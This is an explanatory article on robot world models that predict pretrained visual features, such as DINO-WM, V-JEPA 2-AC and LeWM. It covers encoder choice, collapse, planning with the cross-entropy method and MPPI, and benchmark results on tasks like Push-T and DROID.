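# World Models Built on Pretrained Visual Features: Planning, Accumulated Prediction Error and Generalisation

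## World models, visual encoders and planning: the terms and the test tasks

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene changes when an agent takes given actions. A robot with one can compare the likely results of several movements before it moves. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that living things do something similar with working models of their surroundings. In machine learning the term became common after 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained game-playing agents inside a learned simulation. Researchers now apply it to very different systems, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. For planning, it is enough to define a world model narrowly, as a model that takes a state of the world and an action and returns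 the next state.

### What a world model predicts

World models differ most in what they predict. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers, distinguishes models that predict pixels or image tokens, models that predict how a compact internal state changes over time, and models that predict abstract features.

Genie, from Google DeepMind, is a pixel predictor. Its developers trained it on internet videos with no record of anyone's actions, and it generates two-dimensional game worlds that respond to a player. Anyone can check a pixel prediction by looking at it, but a planner has to compare hundreds of possible futures, which takes a lot of computation if each one is a video. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the computation needed for video generation as one reason to predict something other than images.

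Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, represents each observation as a compact latent state, a set of numbers. It learns this representation by training the model to reconstruct the camera image and to predict the reward, a score that a programmer defines for doing the task well. Dreamer then uses the model's predictions to train a policy, a network that maps states directly to actions. TD-MPC2 also learns from the reward but does not reconstruct images. Because both models train on rewards, they are limited to tasks for which someone has defined one.

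A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) world model uses neither signal. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, reserve the name for models whose dynamics are learned only from the error in predicting the next embedding (latent state). The user states the task at test time, usually with a picture of the desired outcome, so one model can serve many goals. However, Terver and colleagues acknowledge that there is no straightforward way to use such a model to maximise a reward that accumulates over time without a separate reward model. There are still few JEPA models. Wang and colleagues counted five among 163 papers that built a system, though their survey concentrated on generative models and so probably understates the share.

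The approach goes back to Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, dated 27 June 2022. LeCun proposed training an encoder and a predictor together, so that the predictor can predict the embedding of one view from the embedding of another. In a world model, the two views are the present and the future. LeCun also made planning with such a model central to the design. He argued against predicting pixels because most differences between images (lighting, texture, sensor noise) are irrelevant to action, so a model that must reproduce them wastes capacity.

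The Shanghai team accepts that exact pixels are the wrong final goal, but objects that reconstruction is a good way to find out what a compressed representation has lost. Training a separate decoder is a simple way to meet part of that objection. Zhou and colleagues trained one to turn predicted features back into pictures, purely for inspection, and did not use it to train the predictor.

LeCun's proposal included an extra variable to represent whatever the present leaves undetermined, so that one situation could lead to several predicted futures. Most current JEPA world models omit it and predict a single future. Terver and colleagues point out that a predictor trained on squared error learns the average of the possible futures, and the average of a cup falling left and a cup falling right may resemble neither. Their test tasks have deterministic dynamics, so the problem doesn't show up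 there. LeCun's company AMI Labs, founded in Paris in December 2025, now pursues the JEPA approach.

### What a frozen encoder supplies

The encoder is the network that turns an image into features. A self-supervised encoder learns without human labels, from a task constructed out of the images or videos themselves. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from still images, in large part by self-distillation, in which two copies of the network receive different crops of the same picture and one copy has to match the other's output. A match is possible because the crops share content, such as objects and their parts. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns from video by predicting the features of hidden parts of a clip from the visible ones.

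These encoders cut an image into small squares and produce one feature vector for each, called the patch features. Patch features are only modestly smaller than the image, although papers often call them "compact". Zhou and colleagues feed DINOv2 images of 196 by 196 pixels, which hold 115,248 numbers across three colour channels. The output is a 14 by 14 grid of patches with 384 numbers each, or 75,264 in total. The benefit therefore has to come from what the numbers describe. DINOv2 also produces a single vector of 384 numbers for the whole image, which is far smaller but keeps much less information about where things are.

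A frozen encoder is one whose weights stay unchanged while the world model trains. DINO-WM trains a predictor on the features of a frozen DINOv2, and V-JEPA 2-AC does the same with V-JEPA 2. Freezing the encoder prevents collapse, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in their description of DINO-WM in *stable-worldmodel*. Collapse can occur when an encoder and a predictor train together on prediction error alone, because they can bring the error to zero by giving every image the same features, which makes the predictions useless. Models that train both parts together, such as *LeWorldModel* (2026), need an additional penalty to prevent this. The drawback of freezing is that if the encoder discards a detail the task depends on, training the predictor cannot recover it.

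### From one prediction to a plan

Write zₜ for the latent state at time t and aₜ for the action. The predictor P gives an estimate of the next latent state:

ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ)

(In practice P also receives a few earlier states and actions, because a single still image does not reveal velocity.) To look further ahead, the planner feeds the estimate back in:

ẑₜ₊₂ = P(ẑₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

Such a chain of predictions is called a rollout. Its first state comes from a camera image, and every later state is the predictor's own output. The planner tries many action sequences, usually with a sampling search called the cross-entropy method, and keeps those whose rollouts end closest to the latent state of the goal image. Under model predictive control, the agent carries out only the first part of the best plan, then observes and plans again.

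The planning horizon is the number of predictor steps over which the planner evaluates a plan. This can differ from the number of environment steps, because one predictor step can cover several. The number of environment steps per predictor step is called the frameskip. Zhou and colleagues introduced it because neighbouring frames look so alike that predicting the next one is hardly a meaningful task. With a frameskip of five, the predictor receives five successive actions joined into one input and predicts the frame at the end of them.

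In the experiments of Terver and colleagues, a horizon of six with a frameskip of five covers 30 environment steps. On real-robot recordings sampled four times a second, their horizon of three covers three quarters of a second. A task can be longer than the horizon. Their Metaworld tasks need at least 60 actions, twice the 30 that one plan covers, so the agent has to replan during the task.

Two problems limit such plans. The first is compounding error. Each prediction in a rollout is slightly wrong and the next one builds on it, so by the end of the horizon the predicted scene may bear little resemblance to what the actions would really produce. The second is distribution shift, a difference between the situations at test time and those in the training data. A predictor learns only the dynamics in that data, so its predictions may be wrong for an unfamiliar room, object or robot. Compounding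 error can itself cause distribution shift, even in a familiar room, because a rollout that has drifted gives the predictor latent states unlike any in its training data.

### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Papers on these models often report "zero-shot" results. The term always implies that nobody adjusts the model's weights for the test, but it covers at least three situations that differ greatly in difficulty.

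The mildest test of generalisation is a new goal in a known environment. In the main experiments of Zhou and colleagues, for example, the model trains on recorded movements in one maze and at test time receives a start and a goal in that maze. The task is new in that the model had no reward or demonstration for it, but the walls and physics are the same as in the training data.

New layouts and objects make a task harder. Zhou and colleagues built three tests with such changes. In WallRandom, the wall and its door stand at positions absent from training. In PushObj, the agent pushes blocks of two shapes absent from training. GranularRandom puts fewer than half as many loose particles on a table as in training. The WallRandom model had trained on many wall positions and the PushObj model on four shapes, but the GranularRandom model had trained on only one number of particles. Success on WallRandom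 is therefore evidence that a model can interpolate between layouts like those in its training data, a weaker ability than handling a new kind of variation. Maes and colleagues extend these tests to controlled changes in colour, size, shape, lighting and physical properties such as friction.

The most demanding meaning is a new laboratory or robot setting. Terver and colleagues trained a model on DROID, a collection of real robot-arm recordings, and tested it without further training on Robocasa, a simulated kitchen. Both have a Franka arm, and the researchers reduced other differences between the two settings. They fitted the simulated arm with the gripper used in DROID, rescaled the actions and repeated each one five times to match the simulator's control rate. They also moved the virtual camera to roughly the DROID viewpoint, because the predictions went wrong without this change.

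### The recurring test tasks

Most experiments use tasks from the same small set. The agent receives images of the current state and the goal, and has a limited number of steps to reach the goal. All the tasks below run in simulation except DROID, which consists of recordings. Rope and Granular have no pass mark. Their score is the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point in the final arrangement to the nearest point in the goal arrangement, and from each goal point to the nearest final point.

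| Task | What the agent does | What counts as success | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Drives a ball with inertia through a maze | The ball reaches the target position | Zhou and colleagues |
| Wall | Moves from one room to another through a door | The agent reaches the target position | Zhou and colleagues |
| TwoRoom | Navigates two connected rooms, much as in Wall | The agent reaches the goal within the step budget | Maes and colleagues |
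| Push-T | Pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface | Pusher and block both match the goal within 25 steps | Zhou and colleagues |
| Rope | Rearranges a soft rope with a robot arm | Chamfer distance to the goal; lower is better | Zhou and colleagues |
| Granular | Gathers about a hundred particles into a square | Chamfer distance to the goal; lower is better | Zhou and colleagues |
| Metaworld | Moves a robot arm to a point, in one version around a wall | The arm reaches the goal position within 100 steps | Terver and colleagues |
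| OGBench Cube | Moves a cube with a robot arm | The cube reaches its goal within the step budget | Maes and colleagues |
| DROID | Proposes actions for recorded start and goal images of a real arm | Closeness to the recorded actions, scored from 0 to 80 | Terver and colleagues |
| Robocasa | Reaches for or places objects in a kitchen | Reach: gripper within 0.2 simulator units of the object; Place: object within 0.15 of its target | Terver and colleagues |

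Tests with the same task name can differ in how the start and goal are chosen. Some researchers draw both at random. Others take both from one recorded trajectory, with the goal a fixed number of steps after the start. Maes and colleagues prefer recorded trajectories for comparisons because the goal is then certain to be reachable, so a failure must come from the model or the planner. Success still depends on the distance between start and goal, so a success rate on Push-T means little unless that distance is reported.

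Zhou and colleagues computed their success rates from 50 start-and-goal pairs, so a rate of 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points. They evaluated Rope and Granular on only ten trials each because those simulations run slowly.

DROID scores need the most care to interpret, because no robot moves during the test. Terver and colleagues filmed 16 videos of a Franka arm in their own laboratory and measured the error E between the planner's actions and the recorded ones. The score is 800 × (0.1 − E), or zero if E exceeds 0.1. A plan that reaches the same goal by a different route loses points. The error covers only the gripper's position, not its orientation or whether it opens or closes, so a plan can score well even if it would fail to pick anything up.

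## Predicting the next frame's features with a frozen encoder

When the encoder is frozen, the training targets are fixed in advance. Only the predictor is trained, to output the features that the encoder will produce for the next frame. DINO-WM, which appeared in November 2024 and at ICML in 2025, is a good model to start from because it has few parts. Terver and colleagues used it as the base configuration for their experiments.

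### DINO-WM step by step

The training data are recordings of camera images and the actions an agent took between them. Zhou and colleagues used between 1,000 recordings (for Rope and Granular) and 20,000 (for PushObj). Most show random movements, but they made the 18,500 recordings for Push-T by replaying expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise.

DINOv2 converts each image into 196 patch features, each a vector of 384 numbers. The predictor is a transformer with six layers and about 19 million parameters. A transformer takes a set of vectors and repeatedly updates each one with information from the others, an operation called attention. Transformers for images normally begin by cutting the image into patches, but Zhou and colleagues removed that stage because the input already consists of patch vectors.

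A small network turns the action into ten numbers, and DINO-WM appends the same ten numbers to every patch vector. If the agent also has proprioception (readings of its own joints or position), the model appends these in the same way.

The predictor receives up to three recent frames and predicts the frame that follows each one. Given frames 1, 2 and 3, it predicts frames 2, 3 and 4, which provides three training signals per sequence. Because frames 2 and 3 are already in the input, the network could copy them without learning how the scene moves. A causal mask prevents this by blocking attention from each frame to later ones.

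Zhou and colleagues tested the mask on Push-T by training the model with and without it. With one frame of history, both versions succeeded in 76% of trials. With two frames, success rose to 88% with the mask and fell to 36% without it. With three frames, the figures were 92% and 8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop without the mask to copying. A second cause may be that planning starts from a single image, while a predictor without the mask always trains on the full three frames. As Terver and colleagues point out, a masked predictor trains on every history length at once, since its prediction from frame 1 uses only frame 1.

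The mask works on whole frames, and DINO-WM predicts all 196 patches of the next frame at once. IRIS, an earlier world model that also represents an image as a sequence of vectors, predicts those vectors one at a time. Zhou and colleagues argue that predicting the whole frame at once captures its overall structure better, but their mask experiment doesn't test this because it doesn't include a version that predicts patch by patch.

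The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true features. With three frames of history it is

L = ‖P(zₜ₋₂, zₜ₋₁, zₜ, aₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

and the training procedure adds the corresponding terms for the shorter histories. Every z in this formula comes from a real image. Training on true latent states only is called teacher forcing, and it differs from planning, where the predictor has to work from its own output.

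The decoder is optional because no step so far requires an image as output. When Zhou and colleagues used the decoder's reconstruction error to train the predictor, success on Push-T fell from 92% to 80%.

DINO-WM's success on Push-T depended heavily on the amount of training data. It solved 8% of trials with 200 recordings, 48% with 1,000, 72% with 5,000, 88% with 10,000 and 92% with all 18,500. The paper's main results give 90% for the full model, a difference well within the noise of 50 trials. So even with an encoder pretrained on internet images, DINO-WM needed thousands of recordings of the task's physics.

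### V-JEPA 2-AC: a video encoder and a real robot

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the same idea on a larger scale. They trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. They then froze it and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on recordings of a Franka robot arm from the DROID dataset. The resulting model is V-JEPA 2-AC (AC for "action-conditioned").

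The robot dataset is small by comparison. Assran and colleagues cut four-second clips from DROID, sampled them at four frames a second and discarded recordings too short to fill a clip. That left under 62 hours of video, or about 23,000 trajectories, some of which show failed attempts. They call the video "unlabeled" because they used no rewards, task descriptions or marks of success, but it comes with the gripper's recorded state as seven numbers, three for position, three for orientation and one for the fingers. The action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next.

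V-JEPA 2-AC gives the action and the gripper state their own vectors in the input sequence, alongside the 256 patch vectors of each frame, instead of appending actions to the patches. A causal mask again blocks attention to later frames. The loss uses absolute differences instead of the squared ones in DINO-WM, and a second term trains the model on two-step predictions to limit the build-up of error.

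V-JEPA 2 is a video encoder, but V-JEPA 2-AC feeds it one frame at a time, so the predictor has to infer velocities by comparing frames, as in DINO-WM.

The features are even less compact than DINO-WM's. Each frame becomes a 16 by 16 grid of patches with 1,408 numbers per patch, or 360,448 in total, while the original 256 by 256 RGB image has only 196,608.

### The case for predicting features instead of pixels

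The argument for features combines several premises, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

One premise is that planning needs many predictions, so each one has to be fast. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator that they had trained further on DROID, using the same planning method and graphics card for both. Cosmos took four minutes to consider 800 candidates and choose one action. V-JEPA 2-AC considered 8,000 candidates in 16 seconds, about 150 times less time per candidate. It also planned better, picking up a cup and placing it correctly in eight of ten trials, while Cosmos never did. The two tied on grasping a box, each succeeding in two of ten trials.

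This difference is large in practice, but it is between two whole systems. Cosmos is a seven-billion-parameter diffusion model that produces each prediction by removing noise over many steps, while V-JEPA 2-AC needs only one pass through a much smaller network. A small one-pass pixel predictor might also be fast, but the experiment didn't test one.

Another premise, from LeCun, is that a pixel predictor wastes capacity on irrelevant details. Assran and colleagues add that many of these details, such as each blade of grass in a field, are impossible to predict. A feature predictor can ignore them if the encoder has already dropped them. DINO-WM's success rate fell from 92% to 80% when reconstruction error was used to train its predictor, which fits this premise. If that comparison used 50 trials per model, like the main results, the gap is less than two standard errors, so it is suggestive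 at best. Simulated tasks such as Push-T are also a weak test, because they have plain backgrounds and contain almost nothing unpredictable. Ignoring irrelevant details should matter more in a cluttered real room.

Another premise is that seeing is a general skill, while robot data are scarce. If an encoder can learn about objects and space from internet images, the world model only has to learn the effects of actions from the robot's recordings. Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with world models that learn their own representation from the task recordings. On Push-T, DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of trials, IRIS in 32% and DreamerV3 in 30%. On the easier PointMaze and Wall tasks, DINO-WM succeeded in 98% and 96% of trials, respectively, and DreamerV3 in all of them. DreamerV3 normally learns from rewards and acts through a trained policy, but it had neither in this comparison. The results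 therefore show that DINO-WM is better suited to reward-free planning, but not that pretraining is the reason.

Planning depends most directly on the premise that distance between features measures distance from the goal, and the main objection to features applies to this premise. If two scenes differ in a way that matters for the task but have almost the same features, the planner scores them almost equally.

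### Whether the features keep exact positions

Encoders such as DINOv2 learn to give similar features to different views of the same thing. This helps with recognising a cup, but a robot also has to know where the cup is, sometimes to within a few millimetres. In DINO-WM each patch covers 14 by 14 pixels, so an object can shift by several pixels without leaving its patch, and such a shift may barely change the features.

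*LeWorldModel* tests what the features of several models contain by training small networks, called probes, to read positions and angles from them. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the features, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. In the TwoRoom navigation task, the linear probe's estimates of the agent's position had a correlation of 0.82 with the true position when it used DINOv2 features, and 0.996 when it used features from encoders trained on the task. The nonlinear probe's estimates were almost perfect with all of these features.

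On Push-T, DINOv2 features gave the most accurate linear estimates of the block's position and angle. For the much smaller pusher, their linear estimates correlated well with the truth (0.977), but the squared error was 36 times that of LeWM, the model that *LeWorldModel* introduces. The nonlinear probe removed this problem too.

DINOv2 therefore retains positions, but sometimes in a form that only a nonlinear probe can recover. Those positions may have little influence on the planner's result, because the planner just subtracts one set of features from another and squares the differences.

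V-JEPA 2-AC shows this imprecision on a robot. For a task in which the gripper had to move in a known direction, Assran and colleagues plotted the planning cost of different single movements. The movement with the lowest cost was in the right direction but covered only about half the correct distance. The robot still reached its target because it observed and planned again after every action.

Giving the model exact positions helps, as it should if visual features are imprecise about position. Terver and colleagues found that models trained with proprioception did consistently better than models trained without it. In Metaworld, without joint readings, the arm moved close to the goal and then oscillated around it. They explain that small physical movements near the goal barely change the distance between embeddings.

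This supports the objection but doesn't show which part of the system loses the precision. In the simulated tasks, the joint readings were added to both the predictor and the planning cost, where their distance from the goal had a weight of 0.1. Either addition could explain the improvement. The probe results suggest it was the one to the cost, since the features already contained the position. Joint readings are also only a partial remedy, because they describe the robot's body but not the position of the cup, and different robots may report them in different coordinates. Terver and colleagues left proprioception out of their final DROID model, and they note that its readings are not aligned between DROID and the simulated kitchen where they also tested that model.

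### Which encoder, and how large a predictor

The choice of features made a larger difference than any change to the predictor except the mask. Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of world model on four sets of features. Two were DINOv2's patch features and its single vector for the whole image. The other two came from R3M, a network trained on videos of people handling objects, and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both networks produce one vector per image. The table includes Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to match a whole target pose.

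| Features | PointMaze | Wall | Reacher | Push-T | Rope (lower is better) | Granular (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| DINOv2 single vector | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| R3M | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.08 | 0.90 |

Patches and single vectors perform almost equally well on PointMaze, but patches do much better on every other task. The two DINOv2 rows are the most informative because they come from the same network. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a single vector loses the spatial detail that manipulation needs. That is right for these encoders, whose training did little to encourage recording exact positions in one vector. But the limit doesn't apply to all single vectors, since LeWM represents a frame with only 192 numbers and solves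 Push-T about as often as DINO-WM.

Terver and colleagues then compared image encoders with video encoders, using networks of the same size and the same number of patch vectors per time step. DINOv2 and DINOv3 clearly outperformed V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. The researchers attribute this to DINO features separating objects more sharply. When an object moves, only the few patches it covers change, which the predictor can learn easily. V-JEPA features spread an object over overlapping groups of patches, so its motion is harder to isolate.

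DINO encoders may also have done better because the video encoder was given clips without motion. To make the inputs comparable, Terver and colleagues duplicated each frame and gave the pair to the video encoder as a two-frame clip, which worked better than the other ways of encoding frames they tried. V-JEPA 2 is good at capturing motion, but a world model that encodes frames one at a time cannot use that strength. In a test by Assran and colleagues of identifying the action in a short video, classifiers using V-JEPA 2 features were right 75.3% of the time, against 50.7% for DINOv2. DINO encoders are therefore better suited to the current frame-by-frame design, but a design that encodes real clips could give a different result.

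The newer DINOv3 beat DINOv2 only on DROID and the simulated kitchen Robocasa, the two environments that look most like photographs. Terver and colleagues suggest this is because DINOv3's training images resemble such scenes more closely. On PointMaze and Wall, models with DINOv3 took longer to train and ended with lower success rates.

Terver and colleagues found that neither a larger encoder nor a deeper predictor helped in the simulated tasks. A six-layer predictor was enough for most of them, and three layers may be enough for Wall and PointMaze. On DROID, success kept rising with encoder size and predictor depth, and the best predictor had 12 layers, the most they tried. They offer three possible reasons why larger models did not help in simulation. The tasks may be too simple to need more capacity. A larger embedding may make nearby states harder for the planner to tell apart. Larger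 models may also have needed more training than the fixed budget allowed. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, and only the first would mean that size does not matter for simple tasks in general.

The way actions enter the predictor mattered less. Terver and colleagues compared three methods: appending actions to patches, as in DINO-WM; using separate action vectors, as in V-JEPA 2-AC; and adaptive layer normalisation, in which the action rescales the signals inside every layer. Adaptive layer normalisation was best on average by a small margin, but appending worked best on Metaworld. History length had a clearer effect. Performance improved greatly from one frame to two, peaked at three frames in simulation and five on DROID, and fell with longer histories.

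Terver and colleagues combined the best choices into two models, one for simulation and one for robot data. The simulation model reached 70.2% on Push-T and 78.8% on Wall, while DINO-WM reached 66.0% and 64.1% in the same evaluation. The robot-data model scored 48.2 on DROID, compared with 39.4 for DINO-WM and 42.9 for a retrained V-JEPA 2-AC. These gains are useful but moderate. DINO-WM's 66.0% on Push-T is far below the 90% in its original paper, which used a different evaluation.

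### Training the encoder together with the predictor

All of these models are limited to what a general-purpose encoder captures. Training the encoder on the task's own recordings instead would let it learn features the predictor can use, but it risks collapse, where the encoder gives every frame nearly the same features. Freezing the encoder rules this out.

PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), by Vlad Sobal and colleagues, uses penalties to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same features. *LeWorldModel* describes PLDM's loss as having seven terms. One is the usual prediction error. Across a batch of images, a second term penalises features that vary too little, and a third penalises features that duplicate one another. Two more do the same along each trajectory. Another term keeps successive embeddings close together, and the last requires that a small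 network can infer the action from two successive embeddings. Collapse would reduce the prediction error to zero, but the penalties for low variation would be large.

The disadvantage is that balancing PLDM's seven terms requires setting six weights. *LeWorldModel* tried 256 settings on Push-T and used the best one for every task. That setting gave two of the terms a weight of zero. PLDM's developers had tuned the weights separately for each environment, so comparisons that use a single setting may understate what PLDM can do.

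LeWM replaces the list with a single penalty called SIGReg:

L = prediction error + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Here Z is the set of embeddings in a batch and λ is the one weight that needs tuning. SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Testing for this shape directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions. Each projection gives one number per embedding, and a standard statistical test measures how far those numbers are from a bell curve. SIGReg is the average of this measure over all the directions. If the encoder collapsed, the numbers in each projection would all be the same, which is far from a bell curve, so the penalty would be high. If the projections match a bell curve in every possible direction, the whole distribution is mathematically guaranteed to be Gaussian. Using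 1,024 directions approximates this, and the exact number hardly affected success in the paper's experiments.

The model has about 15 million parameters, 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor. It trains on one graphics card in a few hours.

Maes and colleagues compared the two approaches in *stable-worldmodel*. On Push-T, they trained every model on the expert recordings from DINO-WM, gave the planners the same settings, and tested under conditions that matched the training data. The table also includes TD-MPC2, which performed poorly when it could learn only from recordings, and behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions and does no planning.

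| Method | Encoder | Push-T (% success) | OGBench Cube (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Trained with the predictor | 94 | 72 |
| DINO-WM | Frozen DINOv2 | 92 | 86 |
| PLDM | Trained with the predictor | 78 | 62 |
| Behavioural cloning | No world model | 75 | 84 |
| TD-MPC2 | Trained with the predictor | 12 | 4 |

LeWM and DINO-WM are effectively tied on Push-T, since it would take about 1,300 trials per model to establish a two-point difference at these success rates. LeWM trained only on Push-T recordings, so this task does not require pretraining on internet images, and the poor results of DreamerV3 and IRIS must have a cause other than the lack of such pretraining. *LeWorldModel* also reports that LeWM, using only images, beat a version of DINO-WM that also had proprioception. This suggests that an encoder trained on the task can learn to preserve the positions that DINOv2 represents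 awkwardly.

The tie may not hold under other test conditions. In a separate robustness experiment, Maes and colleagues report much lower success rates on unmodified Push-T, 50.8% for LeWM and 20.0% for DINO-WM.

On Cube, a three-dimensional scene with a robot arm, DINO-WM leads by 14 points. *LeWorldModel* suggests that an encoder is harder to train from scratch on more complex images. Behavioural cloning's 84% success rate without a world model fits this explanation, because in the version that *LeWorldModel* describes, the policy takes DINOv2 patch features as input. If Maes and colleagues used the same version, good visual features account for most of the success on Cube, with or without a planner.

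DINO-WM's lead depends on using more computation. According to *LeWorldModel*, one round of planning takes about 47 seconds with DINO-WM and about one second with LeWM. The two predictors are not very different in size, but DINO-WM is slower because it processes 196 vectors per frame, while LeWM processes one. With the same amount of computation, LeWM did clearly better on both Push-T and Cube. Freezing the encoder is therefore the better choice on Cube only if the user can wait for the slower planning.

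LeWM does worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM on TwoRoom, the simplest of its test tasks. The LeWM paper suggests that SIGReg may be unsuitable for such simple scenes. Two numbers are enough to describe the agent's position, yet the SIGReg penalty forces the embeddings to spread out in 192 dimensions. However, the paper's own probes recovered the agent's position from LeWM's features as accurately as from PLDM's, so the fault may be in the predictor or in the search.

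A more serious problem is that avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee useful features. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, built a task with two balls. One bounces around by itself, and the agent has to move the other to a target without a collision. They trained a small version of LeWM and checked whether the distance between two embeddings reflected how far each ball had moved. The correlation was 0.40 for the bouncing ball but effectively zero (−0.0008) for the ball the agent had to move. The plans succeeded 1.1% of the time.

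LeWM's loss doesn't rule this out. SIGReg requires the embeddings to vary, and the bouncing ball provides enough variation to satisfy it. The prediction error only requires the next embedding to be predictable, which is easier if the embedding leaves things out. Zhu and colleagues call such an encoder "lazy", to distinguish it from a collapsed one.

The remedy is to add a small network during training that has to recover the positions and sizes of the important objects from the embedding. Success rose from 1.1% to 92.4%, and with six bouncing balls it rose from 1.9% to 67.2%. The gains were small on the standard tasks, where LeWM already worked, with success rising from 91.2% to 95.2% on Push-T and from 66.4% to 70.0% on Cube. The extra network isn't needed after training, so it doesn't slow planning. But someone has to decide beforehand which objects matter, and a simulator or an object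 detector has to supply their positions. This partly gives up the advantage of training these models on recordings without anyone specifying the task.

A frozen encoder cannot develop this problem, because the world model's loss never changes its features. However, Zhu and colleagues did not run DINO-WM on the ball task, and the probe results for the small pusher in Push-T give reason to doubt that it would do well. Terver and colleagues mention recent work that keeps the pretrained encoder frozen and trains a small encoder on top of it to select what matters for control.

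## Choosing actions by optimisation at test time

A trained predictor estimates the outcome of a given sequence of actions but does not choose the sequence. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC have no policy network to choose it, so they run a search every time they have to act. The search requires a score for each predicted outcome, where lower is better, and a method for finding actions that lead to low scores.

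### The planning cost

Call the latent state of the goal image z*, and the planning horizon h. Starting from the latent state of the current camera image, the planner rolls out h predictions and computes the planning cost

C(a₀, …, aₕ₋₁) = ‖ẑₕ − z*‖²

The best plan is the action sequence with the lowest C. DINO-WM computes the difference over every patch, so C is low only if the whole predicted scene matches the goal picture, including the position of the robot's arm. The picture may therefore specify more than the user cares about.

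Only the last predicted state counts in this formula, so a plan can move away from the goal without penalty as long as it comes back within the horizon. But if the horizon ends in the middle of a necessary detour, the detour scores worse than standing still.

V-JEPA 2-AC adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. Terver and colleagues found that squared differences worked better overall. The gap was largest on Wall, where their best model succeeded in 78.8% of trials with squared differences and 46.7% with absolute ones. Exceptions include DINO-WM on DROID, which scored slightly higher with absolute differences (41.7 against 39.4).

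### The cross-entropy method

Even a short plan contains many numbers. In the Push-T experiments of Terver and colleagues, a plan has six predictor steps, each covering five movements in two dimensions, which makes 60 numbers. Testing every combination is impossible, so most planners use the cross-entropy method (CEM):

1. Draw N action sequences from a bell curve that has its own mean and spread for each number in the plan. At the start, every mean is 0 and every spread is 1.
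2. Roll out the predictor on each sequence and compute its cost.
3. Keep the K sequences with the lowest cost, called the elites.
4. Replace the means and spreads with those of the elites.
5. Repeat from step 1 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the final mean as the plan.

In a small example of one round, a point at 0 must reach 3 in two moves. The predictor adds up the moves, and the planner draws six samples and keeps two.

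| Sampled moves | End position | Cost | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 16 | |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0 | yes |
| (−0.5, 2) | 1.5 | 2.25 | |

The mean of the two elites is (1.75, 1.0). Their first moves each lie 0.25 from the mean, so the new spread for the first move is √((0.25² + 0.25²) / (2 − 1)) = 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.71 for the second move. The chance that a random sample ends within 0.5 of the target rises from about 3% in the first round to about 45% in the second.

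In the example, the new mean ends at 2.75, which is worse than the sample that reached 3, though later rounds can correct this. The refit also loses the relation between the moves. The elite with the longer first move has the shorter second move, but CEM gives each number its own independent spread, so the next round may combine two long moves and overshoot. For the same reason, if some elites pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their mean may run straight into it.

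For Push-T, Terver and colleagues sampled 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and kept the best ten each time, so one plan took 9,000 rollouts. They chose these settings through a grid search on DINO-WM and report that success is very sensitive to them. Assran and colleagues limited each action sampled for V-JEPA 2-AC to a movement of about 13 centimetres because larger movements are rare in the training data. Terver and colleagues found that a similar limit improved planning.

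### Softer selection and a better starting point

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) replaces the hard cut between elites and the rest with weights. Sample i, with cost Cᵢ, receives a weight proportional to

exp(−(Cᵢ − C_min) / λ)

where C_min is the lowest cost in the round and λ, the temperature, sets how quickly the weights fall. The new mean is the weighted average of the samples. In the example above, with λ = 1, the sample that reached 3 has 44% of the total weight, (2, 0.5) has 34%, (1, 1) has 16%, and the other three share the remaining 5% or so. The new mean is (1.49, 1.10). A lower temperature would move it closer to the best sample.

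CEM and MPPI both normally start from random actions, which wastes much of the first rounds. Chahe and Zhou (2026), in *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation*, started MPPI from a policy's suggestions instead. They adapted Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, to navigation and drew four action sequences from it. The mean and spread of those sequences defined the starting distribution for planning with a world model built on frozen features. The search then used only 32 samples in each of four rounds.

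With V-JEPA 2 features, the typical distance between the planned and recorded paths was 1.65 metres, compared with 1.87 metres for MPPI starting from zero. This baseline was weak because Chahe and Zhou capped the spread at 0.05 on an action scale from −1 to 1, so a search starting from zero could hardly reach large movements in four rounds.

Most of the benefit came from choosing among the policy's suggestions. The policy alone ended 3.02 metres from the recorded end point. Using the world model only to pick the best of four suggestions reduced this to 2.87 metres, and the full search reduced it to 2.88. These figures come from comparisons with recordings, so they don't measure how often a robot would reach its goal.

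### Replanning after each part of the plan

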